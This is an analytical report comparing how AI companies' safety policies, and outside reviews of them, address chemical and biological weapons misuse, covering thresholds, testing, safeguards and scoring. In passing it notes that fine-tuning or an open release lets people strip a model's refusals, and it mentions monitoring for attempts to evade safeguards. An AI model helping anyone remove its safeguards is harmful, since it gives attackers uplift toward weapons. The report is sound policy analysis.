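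Amazon concluded that its own Titan models "do not pose added safety risks" compared with access to the internet alone. This was the right comparison, and Titan Text was still available only to selected customers. But Amazon did not say whether anyone had asked the models about weapons. It brought in outside specialists when its own team lacked the knowledge to assess a risk, but it did not mention biologists among its examples, which were security experts and red-teaming firms.

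Amazon also screened its training data for material that could make its models unsafe, which could have included information about weapons. But when it described the checks on Titan's data in more detail, it listed bias, toxicity, legal problems and quality.

The more worrying models on Bedrock were probably those made by other companies. Anthropic had already found that one of its models, without safeguards, could give an attacker some help. Amazon ran automatic filters over Bedrock customers' questions and the models' answers, and could block chosen topics or suspend customers who repeatedly broke the rules. Amazon did not say whether weapons were among the blocked topics.

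Amazon did not store the questions or answers, and no human reviewed them as part of the filtering. It might share overall figures on misuse with a model's developer, but not the conversations. Businesses want this kind of privacy, but it makes a weapons project harder to spot, because each question may look harmless until someone reads the whole series. Anthropic told the UK that its staff reviewed difficult cases, but they would not have been able to read conversations on Bedrock.

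Customers could also fine-tune a private copy of a model on Bedrock. Amazon presented the private copy as a way to protect customers' data and did not discuss whether fine-tuning could weaken the model's refusals. The danger is similar to that of an open-weight model, except that Amazon can still cut off a customer's access.

### Inflection's promises

Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was a personal assistant and companion. Inflection had asked mental health professionals to check how its models handled sensitive conversations. It had also set up "an effort investigating whether our models present a biosecurity risk", but did not report the findings. It said further red teaming on CBRN risks was "now underway".

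Inflection had some useful general safeguards. Its safety team did not answer to the product team and could delay a launch, and the company barred the release of any model that failed its internal standards. Staff monitored the service around the clock, and "tripwire" systems alerted them when someone seemed to be systematically trying to get around the safeguards. A person seeking help with a weapon might well have triggered an alert, though Inflection did not say it had designed the system with weapons in mind.

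Inflection also made several promises that outsiders could check. It said it would open its bug bounty to more of the public by the end of 2023, publish a detailed technical paper on safety, and release safety documents with every new model.

In March 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, left for Microsoft with most of the staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, it joined Microsoft and 14 other companies in promising to publish a framework for managing severe AI risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes Inflection among the companies that had not done so. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies, and Inflection was still not one of them.

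Inflection does not appear to have published the safety paper or the results of its biosecurity work either. This probably made little difference to the risk of an attack, because the company was no longer a leading developer. But its commitments were fragile, since the people who had made them went on to build models at Microsoft, which had no obligation to keep Inflection's promises.

### The February 2025 frameworks

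In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published the frameworks they had promised at the Seoul summit. Meta went first, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, predicted that several more would follow within a week as companies tried to look as if they were meeting the deadline.

The three companies now had quite similar thresholds for these weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), most companies had adopted slight variations on the same threshold, which a model reaches if it significantly helps people with limited expertise. The table shows the lowest level at which each company must take extra measures.

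| Company | When a model reaches the threshold | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | It meaningfully helps someone with a science education develop and deliver a known CBRN threat, or an expert a new one | Tighten security, and add safeguards that lower the risk to medium before release |
| Meta | Its release could substantially contribute to one of Meta's chemical or biological attack scenarios | Restrict access to the weights, and add safeguards that lower the risk to moderate before release |
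| Amazon | It could guide a non-expert in making and using a CBRN weapon | Add safeguards before release |

Microsoft's and Meta's thresholds are as loosely worded as Anthropic's and OpenAI's early ones. Microsoft defends this choice in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI has a separate document with the same title), arguing that thresholds stated in words are more flexible while the science of testing is still developing.

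### How Microsoft screens its models

Microsoft's framework has four levels for CBRN weapons, from low to critical, which closely resemble the ones OpenAI published in December 2023.

Microsoft first runs standard tests of six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. Only a model with frontier-level results gets a closer assessment for weapons risks, in which testers may fine-tune it or give it extra tools to see how much it can do. This saves work on small models, but none of the six abilities is biology, so a model trained heavily on biological data might do badly at software and spatial reasoning and never get the closer assessment. Microsoft calls general tests the most useful early warning for now, and intends to screen for dangerous abilities more directly as methods improve.

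The definition of the low level is also odd. A model qualifies if it gives only public information about CBRN attacks or if it "does not respond" to such questions. A model may refuse questions it could answer, so testers who took this definition literally could give a knowledgeable model the lowest rating. The fine-tuning in the closer assessment should prevent that, but only if the model gets that far.

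Microsoft measures a model's uplift against the tools already available, including open-weight models. This shows more realistically how much difference a new model makes, but it also means that a powerful open model from any company makes Microsoft's next one look safer. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this problem by leaving rival models out of the comparison. If every developer measured risk Microsoft's way, the total danger could rise a lot without any of them crossing a threshold.

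Microsoft promises to pause development and release of a model if it cannot bring the model's risk down to medium. Executives make the final decision on each release. Neither version of the framework mentions the Deployment Safety Board.

Microsoft revised the framework in February 2026 but did not change the CBRN levels. The first round of tests now applies to any model that counts as frontier under laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Previously it applied to models that Microsoft expected to reach the frontier, or that had taken more than 10^26 calculations to train. The revision weakened the policy in one way, because Microsoft now repeats the closer assessment only if something has materially changed the model's risk, rather than at least every six months.

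The revision also clarifies that Microsoft tests another developer's model if it fine-tunes that model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 calculations to train, Microsoft could use up to 10^25 more before it had to run the tests. That is far more than anyone needs to change how a model behaves on a single subject. The rule therefore seems not to cover OpenAI models that Microsoft sells with few changes, so Microsoft still depends largely on OpenAI's testing for those models.

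But Microsoft now trains more models itself. In *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), Suleyman announced seven new models developed in-house. Microsoft wrote its 2023 promise of outside biosecurity tests for this situation. Government testers may do some of this testing. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes agreements with the US and UK institutes that evaluate AI. The UK agreement covers research on how to test for high-risk abilities and whether safeguards work.

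### What changed in Meta's framework

Meta's first framework answered the question the company had left open in 2023. According to *Meta Takes a Cautionary Approach With AI Policy Document*, Meta would not release a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and it would stop development if the risk was critical. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized Meta for giving no details on how it would assess the risk.

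Meta has since replaced this document with version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which describes three outcomes that it wants to prevent:

- People with low or moderate skills get known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact.
- Skilled, well-resourced groups get weapons as harmful as the worst known ones.
- Skilled groups with extensive resources develop biological weapons with new capabilities.

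For each outcome, Meta has written one or more attack scenarios and listed some of the abilities a model would need. To help unskilled attackers, for example, a model would need expert knowledge and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert. Meta tests for these abilities, usually on a version of the model without safeguards. Testing that version is especially important for an open release, because an attacker can turn the public version into something very similar to it.

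Meta also promises to publish a "preparedness report" with each frontier release, open or closed. The report should explain the test methods, compare the model with human experts where possible, and give reasons for anything Meta leaves out. If Meta first offers a model as a closed service and later releases the weights, it must update the report. In 2023, Meta covered its weapons tests on Llama 2 in a single sentence, which these rules would not have allowed.

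Meta's rule for critical models is now less strict, at least in tone. Its instruction at this level is "Develop with mitigations", and development may continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere in the document, Meta says safeguards must first reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta applies this firmer condition, development would still pause until the safeguards work.

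Meta leaves most of the judgement to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. They assign the risk level before safeguards, and either can approve the release afterwards. Other teams review the evidence, and Meta brings in outside experts "where appropriate", but it does not promise an independent check on the final decision.

### Amazon's first results

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers the models Amazon develops. The companies that built Claude, Llama and the other outside models on Bedrock remain responsible for the main weapons tests on those models. Before releasing its own models, Amazon tests them for dangers involving CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It has told the OECD that it works with outside partners on "updated Critical Capability Thresholds", so the CBRN threshold may change.

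Amazon has applied the framework to Nova, the family of models that followed Titan. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Nova 2.0 Lite Achieves Robust Safety Evaluation under 1M Token FMSF*, Nova 2.0 Lite showed more knowledge of CBRN subjects than earlier versions, but Amazon still judged it safe to release. METR checked and agreed with Amazon's conclusion about automated AI research, but its check did not cover weapons.

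## How specific were the responses on biological and chemical misuse?

The UK government's *Policy Updates* page gave each of the seven companies the same nine links, one for each area in Donelan's letter. This made the policies look more alike than they were. Some companies reported tests or set rules on biological and chemical weapons, but Amazon wrote nothing about them.

### The seven responses compared

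The table covers only what the companies wrote for the summit in autumn 2023. A company gets a "yes" on these terms:

- **Biology, chemistry:** It named this kind of weapon or misuse as a danger. "CBRN" counts for both, and "biosecurity" counts only for biology.
- **Test:** It said that someone had tested a model for chemical or biological misuse, or was doing so.
- **Result:** It said what the test found, however briefly.
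- **Threshold:** It described a level of risk or capability, covering these weapons, at which it would act.
- **Safeguards:** It promised to have protections in place at that threshold, or to pause.
- **Training data:** It said that it removed information relevant to these weapons.
- **Outside checks:** It said that people from outside the company had tested for this kind of misuse, or were doing so.

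"Planned" means the company said it would do this later. "Elsewhere" means the company covered the point only in another of its own documents, which its response mentioned.

| Company | Biology | Chemistry | Test | Result | Threshold | Safeguards | Training data | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No | Elsewhere |
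| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Planned | No | No | No | No | No |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Planned | No | No | No | No | Planned |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planned | Planned | No | Yes |

Some of these judgements were close. Inflection gets a yes for outside checks because it contrasted its specialist testers with its "in-house" teams, although it did not say who the specialists were. Meta gets a no because it did not say that outsiders ran its weapons tests. But anyone could download Llama 2, remove its safeguards and test it, which outsiders could not do with GPT-4 without OpenAI's help.

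Anthropic told the UK that its current models' bioweapons instructions appeared to be unreliable or no better than a search engine's, but it did not mention a test behind this claim, so the claim does not count as a test result. Google DeepMind is recorded as having no thresholds because it was only "exploring" a set of risk categories, whereas OpenAI said it was writing a framework that would cover chemical and biological threats.

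### Results without thresholds

Six companies named biological misuse as a danger, but only three reported a test, two gave a result, and one had a threshold.

No response contained both a test result and a threshold. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could save hours of research, but it had not decided how much help would be too much. Anthropic had a threshold, but its biology findings were in a separate blog post and came without scores. As a result, nobody outside these companies could tell how close a model was to its company's own limit.

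The number of yeses is a poor guide to the quality of a response. Meta has four, all from a single sentence. Anthropic has three, including one for the only promise in the table to hold back a dangerous model.

No company said that it removed information about weapons from its training data. The UK's letter had not asked about this, so the gap is partly the government's fault. Still, the companies' descriptions of their data checks suggest that they were looking for other problems. Inflection said that its legal team and chief executive reviewed all training data, but it did not mention consulting any biologists.

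The letter asked when a company would tell a government about a dangerous model, and no company gave a clear answer. Inflection supported official channels for reporting on models and offered to help design them. Google DeepMind listed "disclosures to appropriate stakeholders" among its possible safeguards. Anthropic said it shared information with government authorities or other labs if it saw sufficiently concerning violations on other platforms, which could lead to a warning about a dangerous user but would not necessarily cover a dangerous model.

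### Chemical weapons

Four companies mentioned chemical weapons, always alongside biological weapons or as part of CBRN. No company described a separate chemical test or gave an example of chemical misuse. Companies discussed biology by itself much more often. Anthropic used bioweapons as its main example of misuse, Google DeepMind and Microsoft planned biosecurity tests, and Inflection had started one.

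OpenAI came closest to addressing chemical misuse specifically, because chemistry was one of the four fields in its tests of GPT-4 and DALL-E 3. But it reported the findings for all four fields together, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-4 was more helpful with chemistry or with biology.

A company with good biosecurity experts could therefore have kept most of these promises without ever consulting a chemist.

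### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's review

In March 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published the fullest outside study of how specific a policy was. Anderson-Samways and colleagues compared Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with the UK's guidance. They chose Anthropic because its policy was the first of its kind and made enough concrete promises to assess.

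Four researchers began with the guidance's 27 detailed recommendations on responsible capability scaling. Each independently picked six that seemed essential, meaning that any policy without them would not significantly reduce catastrophic risk. The researchers discussed their disagreements and kept the eight recommendations that at least two of them considered essential. They combined two about thresholds, which left seven, and judged Anthropic's policy against each without giving scores.

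| Recommendation | Judgement of Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| Assess risks rigorously | Good mix of tests and forecasts, though tests can underestimate a model |
| Monitor models during development and after release | Fairly strong during training, limited after release |
| Set clear risk thresholds | Too vague to verify |
| Proceed only with safeguards in place | A strength |
| Tell the government when a model reaches a threshold | Almost nothing promised |
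| Prepare to pause | A strength |
| Let outsiders verify the work | Starts too late |

The method has limits. Four colleagues made all the judgements and examined only one company. They also assessed Anthropic's scaling policy rather than its response to the UK, and the two differed in places. For example, the four criticised the policy for relying on automated detection after release and thought that people should be involved too, but Anthropic had already told the UK that its staff reviewed difficult cases and audited the automated systems.

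Their criticism of the thresholds is much stronger. They pointed out that experts could easily disagree about whether a model had "substantially" increased the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic provisionally proposed that a model would reach ASL-4, the level above, for misuse when AI became the main source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. They objected that this ties the threshold to the background risk from everything except AI, which can change.

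Anderson-Samways and colleagues explained that if, for example, the background risk of biological misuse rose to 10 per cent a year, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10 per cent before ASL-4 applied. If the background risk fell far enough, a model could reach ASL-4 without becoming any more dangerous. A careless company could also pick whichever estimate of the background risk suited it.

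The fixed limits they preferred, based on the risks other industries accept, would avoid this. They tentatively suggested starting ASL-4 at the maximum risk an industry accepts and ASL-3 at a hundredth of that. Under the most lenient industry maximum, ASL-4 would start at a risk of one in 10,000 a year and ASL-3 at one in a million a year. Both thresholds apply to the risk before the company adds safeguards.

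Since no test of a model produces a yearly probability, an outsider would still need a test result to compare with a stated limit.

The researchers wanted a separate threshold for biological misuse partly because it would require different safeguards than hacking would. A software company can sometimes fix a security flaw within days, whereas developing a new vaccine takes far longer. Anthropic had already started testing these areas separately, with different ASL-3 limits for biology, hacking and autonomy in its safety report on Claude 3. The researchers did not ask for a separate chemical threshold, and their review mentioned chemical weapons only as part of CBRN.

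The researchers found that Anthropic's policy mentioned consulting governments only in its emergency clause, so a model could become dangerous enough in biology to reach ASL-3 without Anthropic having promised to tell any government. They wanted companies to choose a specific point for an alert, such as ASL-3 or ASL-4. Anthropic could have done this in 2023, since it did not need better tests to decide whom to tell.

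Anderson-Samways and colleagues asked for outside scrutiny of the test methods and individual results at ASL-3 or sooner, whereas Anthropic planned external audits only at ASL-4. The researchers compared such scrutiny to that in aviation, where aircraft makers inspect their suppliers and government authorities inspect the aircraft makers.

### Why outsiders cannot check "substantially"

Suppose a company promises extra safeguards if a model "substantially increases" the risk of biological misuse. The company gives people a planning exercise based on harmless substitutes and counts how many succeed. The numbers below are invented.

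| People tested | Successes per 100 with the internet alone | With the internet and an older chatbot | With the internet and the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with one biology course | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Biologists with doctorates | 60 | 64 | 66 |

The new model doubles the students' success rate compared with the internet alone, but it helps only two more students in every 100 than the older chatbot does. It raises the biologists' success rate by a tenth, from 60 to 66. The company could honestly publish any of these comparisons, and each would give readers a different impression of the model.

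Even if the company publishes the whole table, readers do not know what it means by "substantially". The students' results trigger the safeguards if the word means that success must at least double, but not if it means at least 20 more successes per 100 people.

To check the promise, an outsider needs to know the *baseline* (what people can do without the model), the *test population* (who takes the test) and the *cut-off* (how large a difference counts). Otherwise, the company can choose all three after seeing the results.

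Anthropic partly specified a baseline in 2023. It excluded other AI models, which would rule out the comparison with the older chatbot. But its examples were "search engines or textbooks", and someone with a search engine can find far more than someone with a textbook. Amazon compared its Titan models with internet access alone. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with search engines and said that outside experts had done the testing, which gives some idea of the test population. None of the seven companies gave a cut-off.

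### The case for saying less

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. Publishing test questions would reveal what experts think an attacker most needs to know. Results for each subject would reveal where a model is most useful to an attacker, and anyone can copy a published jailbreak. The UK Government warned in the guidance that news of a dangerous capability could motivate others to acquire it.

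Google DeepMind wrote that some members of the Frontier Model Forum had discovered capabilities in "an area of security concern", but it did not name the area, which was probably biology. Anthropic, another member, had published a blog post in July about its own biology tests, so leaving out the name protected very little.

Testing methods were also immature. The UK Government acknowledged that many properties of models had no accepted tests, and that it was unclear how reliable or predictive the existing tests were. Amazon argued that researchers still had to agree on what a "capability" was and how capabilities related to risk. A cut-off published in October 2023 might have been little more than a guess, and a company that stayed below it could have given the public false confidence.

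### How far this excuses the gaps

A company can publish the threshold for a test without publishing the test itself. In the invented example, it could promise extra safeguards if at least 10 more students in every 100 succeed with the model than with the internet alone. Outsiders would then know the baseline, the test population and the cut-off, but an attacker would learn nothing about biology.

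Keeping the questions secret would make such a threshold more reliable, because developers cannot train a model to do badly on questions they have never seen. Google DeepMind already used secret tests of this kind for its internal safety checks.

The state of the science justifies an inaccurate threshold more than it justifies having none. The UK Government expected companies to revise their thresholds as testing improved, and suggested making them public so that outsiders could examine them. OpenAI published provisional levels within two months of its response. These had no numerical cut-off for CBRN weapons, but readers could still see what would stop a release.

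Companies could have filled many of the other gaps without revealing dangerous details. The UK Government suggested that developers could share how long they spent on tests, the testers' expertise, independence and access, and what the tests might miss. Anthropic had disclosed that its biology testing took more than 150 hours. OpenAI and Meta gave no such figure for their weapons tests, and Amazon did not say whether it had tested Titan for chemical or biological misuse.

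Companies had a better case for secrecy about their training data. A list of the documents a company had removed would help an attacker, and the UK Government told developers to store such material securely. But a company could say that it had removed dangerous documents, and that biologists had helped to find them, without listing any.

Outside checks matter more if the evidence has to stay secret, because the public then has to rely on someone who has seen it. The UK Government proposed giving the authorities the full information and the public a summary. Some of this sharing with authorities was probably already happening in private, since Anthropic was briefing officials on its biology tests.

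NIST, the US standards agency, has since publicly described some of the methods that the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes used to test a model. Another AI model marked most of the answers, and a person who knew the correct answers checked the marking. A scientific expert also examined the model as it worked. These details let readers judge the quality of the testing without seeing the questions.

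Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration declined to publish its AI security framework, and that prominent organisations on both the left and the right wrote to request its release. A confidential government check may catch a dangerous model, but the public cannot judge how strict the check is unless the government publishes the rules.

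## How did outside reviewers rate the policies?

Outside reviewers began grading the policies within days of publication, and other groups have graded the same companies since. None gave a separate score for chemical and biological misuse, so the rankings cannot show which company handled it best. Some of the comments and evidence behind the scores are more useful.

### The Cambridge scores

*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared six companies' policies with the 42 practices in the guidance. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the results by 31 October 2023. The scores do not cover Inflection, whose policy came out late.

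The 15 reviewers included AI safety researchers, forecasters, regulation experts and people who work on language model security. The published list of their backgrounds does not mention biology or chemistry.

A company got two points for each practice its policy met, one if it "maybe" met the practice and none if it failed. A perfect score was therefore 84 points. At least two people assigned or checked each score. The reviewers gave an A for 90 per cent or more, dropped a letter for every ten percentage points below that, and gave an F for anything under 50. The points in this table are calculated from the percentages.

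| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade | Where it mainly lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Data input controls |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Model reporting and information sharing |
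| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security controls and misuse monitoring |

Only one point separated OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If a reviewer had changed a single "maybe" to a "yes", the three companies would have tied, so their order in the middle of the ranking means very little.

Anthropic led by only six points. It was the only company that had published a policy on responsible capability scaling, which was worth 14 points, so that area alone could explain its entire lead.

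Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that no company met several of the practices, including inviting outsiders to examine training data and preparing for the worst kinds of misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. These two practices matter more for biological weapons than most others on the list. No company did particularly well on sharing information with governments. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, though the reviewers suspected that its wording was too vague.

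The reviewers did not comment on weapons. They came closest when they linked Meta's low score to the dispute over open release. They also praised Google DeepMind for requiring its research teams to apply to a dedicated data team before using data to train a model. Such a team could keep dangerous biological information out of a model, but only if someone on it checked for it.

### How little weapons counted

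Of the 42 practices, at most five mention weapons or dangerous biology. Three refer to biology and one to chemical weapons. The companies in this table are hypothetical, and each gets full marks except on the practices it ignores.

| What the company ignores | Practices | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that mentions weapons or dangerous biology | 5 | 10 | 88% |
| Everything that mentions biology | 3 | 6 | 93% |
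| The one practice that mentions chemical weapons | 1 | 2 | 98% |
| Everything about identifying AI-generated material | 3 | 6 | 93% |

The first company would have scored higher than Anthropic. The second would have earned an A, with the same score as a company that took biological risk seriously but did nothing about watermarks.

Even these figures probably exaggerate how much weapons counted in the ratings. None of the practices has weapons in its title, so a company could satisfy "Implement model input and output filters" by describing a filter for hate speech, and might have lost no points for leaving out weapons.

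The real scores have the same problem. Microsoft scored one point higher than OpenAI, although OpenAI reported weapons-related tests of two products and Microsoft reported none of its own. Amazon scored nine points higher than Meta, even though Meta said it had tested for biological or chemical weapons and Amazon did not mention them.

The scores are still somewhat relevant to biological and chemical risk, because a company that protects its model's weights and plans for a pause is better prepared for any dangerous capability, including a biological one. Meta's lost marks on misuse monitoring also reflect a real difficulty with open-weight models. But the scores for particular practices are more useful here than the total, which mixes them with too much else.

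### Soares and Gray

Nate Soares, posting as So8res, reviewed the policies on the eve of the summit with help from a colleague, Matthew Gray. They skipped Inflection because it was a late addition. Gray had read the policies more closely than Soares, who had only skimmed them, and both drew on what they already knew about the companies.

Soares ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The gaps were especially large between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, between Microsoft and Amazon, and between Amazon and Meta. Gray ranked OpenAI level with Anthropic and otherwise kept the same order. Soares thought none of the policies was close to adequate, but that most of the companies were doing better than "sheer denial" of the main risks.

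Soares was mainly worried that AI smarter than people would escape human control, and he judged the government's nine requests on that basis. He called most of them "fine asks". He thought tests of a model's capabilities were harmless and could be useful, though someone still had to decide what to do when a test set off an alarm. He called monitoring for misuse "nice to have" and considered controls on training data fairly minor. Someone mainly worried about biological weapons would probably have rated both much higher, because monitoring can catch a person looking for dangerous information and data controls can keep that information out of a model.

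Weapons did affect one placing. Soares ranked Microsoft above Google DeepMind in an early draft. Gray objected that Google DeepMind clearly had catastrophes in mind, since it had mentioned a model helping someone assemble a bioweapon, while Microsoft never mentioned biological risks. This helped persuade Soares to switch them. But Gray was mistaken about Microsoft, which had promised outside biosecurity tests of any highly capable models it trained itself. The promise was short and covered only future models, so Google DeepMind may still have deserved the higher place.

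Gray also criticized Google DeepMind more sharply for its answer on monitoring misuse, in which the company described using AlphaFold usage records to measure the benefits to researchers. Gray pointed out that the company could have checked whether anyone was using AlphaFold to find proteins that might harm people. No other reviewer raised such a specific point about biological misuse.

### The call for independent risk assessment

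Soares thought the most serious omission from the government's list was independent risk assessment. He wanted a panel of actuaries, who normally estimate risks for insurers, to judge how dangerous each company was without considering the value of its products. The panel's estimates could help decide whether a company should be allowed to continue, or set a kind of insurance premium that the company would pay to the people it put at risk.

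Soares also listed four other priorities for governments:

- limit the computing power and capabilities of AI models
- keep track of the chips used to train them
- stop the development of better chips
- plan for what to do if companies find dangers they cannot fix

The UK's exercise relied on companies to describe their own safety work, a weakness that an independent panel would have addressed. Gray thought the policies contained little to evaluate. One company offered at most $15,000 for reports of flaws and another offered $20,000, but it was hard to say whether the difference mattered.

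The risk from biological weapons would be hard for actuaries to estimate, though. They usually work from long records of past losses, and no such record exists for attacks planned with AI. The panel would have had to rely on expert guesses, as the companies did, but its experts would have had no product to sell.

### Mowshowitz's review

After the summit, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed all seven companies in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. He agreed with most of the Cambridge ranking but thought it underrated OpenAI, whose policies he considered clearly the second best. He attributed the mistake to grading companies one question at a time, because a company can earn points for many minor practices and still have no plan for the most important danger.

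Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's scaling policy a real document with real commitments, but was much less impressed by the rest of its answers. He thought OpenAI said the right things but committed to nothing specific, and Google DeepMind had some good ideas, especially monitoring a model's performance during training, but did not make them binding. In his view, Amazon and Microsoft treated the problem as someone else's responsibility, and Meta refused even to promise that it would keep the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model private.

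Some of these verdicts are a poor guide to how well the policies address chem-bio misuse. Mowshowitz criticised Google DeepMind for thinking only about misuse, which is a fault if the main worry is an AI that escapes control but not if it is a person trying to make a weapon. Mowshowitz also dismissed Inflection's policy as having "no content", although Inflection had said it was testing its models for CBRN risks and had staff monitoring its service around the clock.

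In comments on Anthropic's thresholds, Mowshowitz wanted companies to state exactly what they feared a person could do with a model, and to put numbers on the likelihood and the harm. Otherwise it would be too easy to "weasel out". Mowshowitz also found it odd that Anthropic's provisional ASL-4 threshold compared AI with other sources of risk, since a model's danger depends on what it enables people to do. Anderson-Samways and colleagues later made much the same objection.

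Mowshowitz also doubted that Anthropic's promise to pause training would have much effect. Anthropic had to pause only if it lacked the required security, and it could put that security in place whenever it liked, so no test result would stop training permanently. The limits on releasing a model were stronger, because the model itself had to pass a test.

### Objections to the scores

The Cambridge reviewers marked the companies against guidance that some companies had not seen when they wrote their answers. Anthropic sent its answers to the government three weeks before the guidance came out. It lost most of its marks on data controls, where Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought it had misunderstood the government as asking only about users' data. The question in Donelan's letter concerned privacy, copyright and bias, so Anthropic's reading was not unreasonable. Data controls were worth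 eight points. If Anthropic scored nothing there, full marks would have raised it from 82 to 92 per cent, and from a B to an A.

However, officials had shared the guidance with companies before publication, so Anthropic may have had time to add something. The score also fairly measures what the published policy lacked, whoever was at fault.

The reviewers described the 42 practices as ones that companies "should be following". The UK government had been more cautious, calling the guidance an early contribution to the discussion that would need regular updating. But its press release also used the phrase "best practices", so the reviewers did not invent the standard. Anthropic's score of 82 per cent still does not mean that it neglected 18 per cent of its duties.

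A company may also have done more than it wrote down. Amazon had promised in July to test for biological risks, and it may have done some of that work even though it said nothing about it in the autumn. But reviewers can only credit work that is known outside the company.

The hardest objection to answer is that a good policy does not guarantee good conduct. Anthropic led largely because of its scaling policy, which included a promise to pause that it weakened in 2026. OpenAI lost marks because it had not yet published such a policy. It had, however, spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before release, which Mowshowitz counted in its favour. Soares made the same complaint about the whole exercise, arguing that companies' behaviour mattered more than their written answers.

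Written promises make it possible to check a company's conduct later. Critics could show what Anthropic had given up only because they had the text of its 2023 policy.

### The White House study

Some later reviewers looked for evidence of what companies had done. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the first seven had made in July 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence for a yes by the end of 2024.

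Two of the four researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76 per cent. All four then discussed the rest. They blamed many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each got 67 per cent, and Inflection got 37. The average for all 16 companies was 53.

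One question bearing directly on weapons was whether a company's red teaming covered every risk named in the commitment, including biological and chemical threats, hacking, a model's control of other systems, and harm to society. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point.

That is good evidence about those two companies but weak evidence about the others, because a company that tested thoroughly for biological weapons but not for bias would have got no point. Google got no point, for example, although it was already testing its models for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks in May 2024. The point was worth only 3 per cent of the total.

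Watermarking was worth four points. Fourteen companies got all four, in many cases because they made no audio or images that needed a watermark. Inflection, one of the fourteen, got more than a third of its 11 points from watermarking. But its unpublished biosecurity work earned no points on the question about risks.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure must be right. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero and none of the other five got more than two of the three points, so the average could not have been higher than 21 per cent.

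The researchers used only information that companies had published, excluding news reports and leaks. They acknowledged that a company might have kept a promise without saying so, and that secrecy about security can be justified. Their scores reflect what companies did more closely than the Cambridge scores do, but still depend on what each company chose to disclose.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, also relies mostly on public information, but the institute's staff added news reports, outside test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give the 37 indicators. A company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas, on the American scale where an A is worth 4 points and an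 F none.

Only four of the companies that answered the UK's request appear in the Index. The table compares their grades with their scores in the White House study.

| Company | White House study | Index, overall | Index, risk assessment | Index, safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | C | C+ | C |
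| Meta | 67% | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Inflection | 37% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

Chemical and biological testing falls mainly under risk assessment, which also covers tests for hacking, manipulation and other dangers. Risk assessment makes up a sixth of the overall grade. If OpenAI's grade for it fell from a C+ to an F, the company's overall score would drop from 2.28 to about 1.9, which is a C-. The overall grade therefore measures weapons testing no better than the Cambridge total did.

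The evidence given to the experts is much more informative. All four companies had tested their main models for chemical or biological risks and published some account of the results:

- **Anthropic** could not say with confidence whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed its threshold for known weapons, so it applied strong safeguards anyway. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts took part in its red teaming.
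- **OpenAI** treated GPT-5.5 as High but below Critical, and again concentrated on biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and a US government institute also tested the model's biological capabilities.
- **Google DeepMind** found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached even the early warning for its CBRN threshold.
- **Meta** rated its Muse Spark model as high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower afterwards. It brought in four outside organisations for help with biosecurity.

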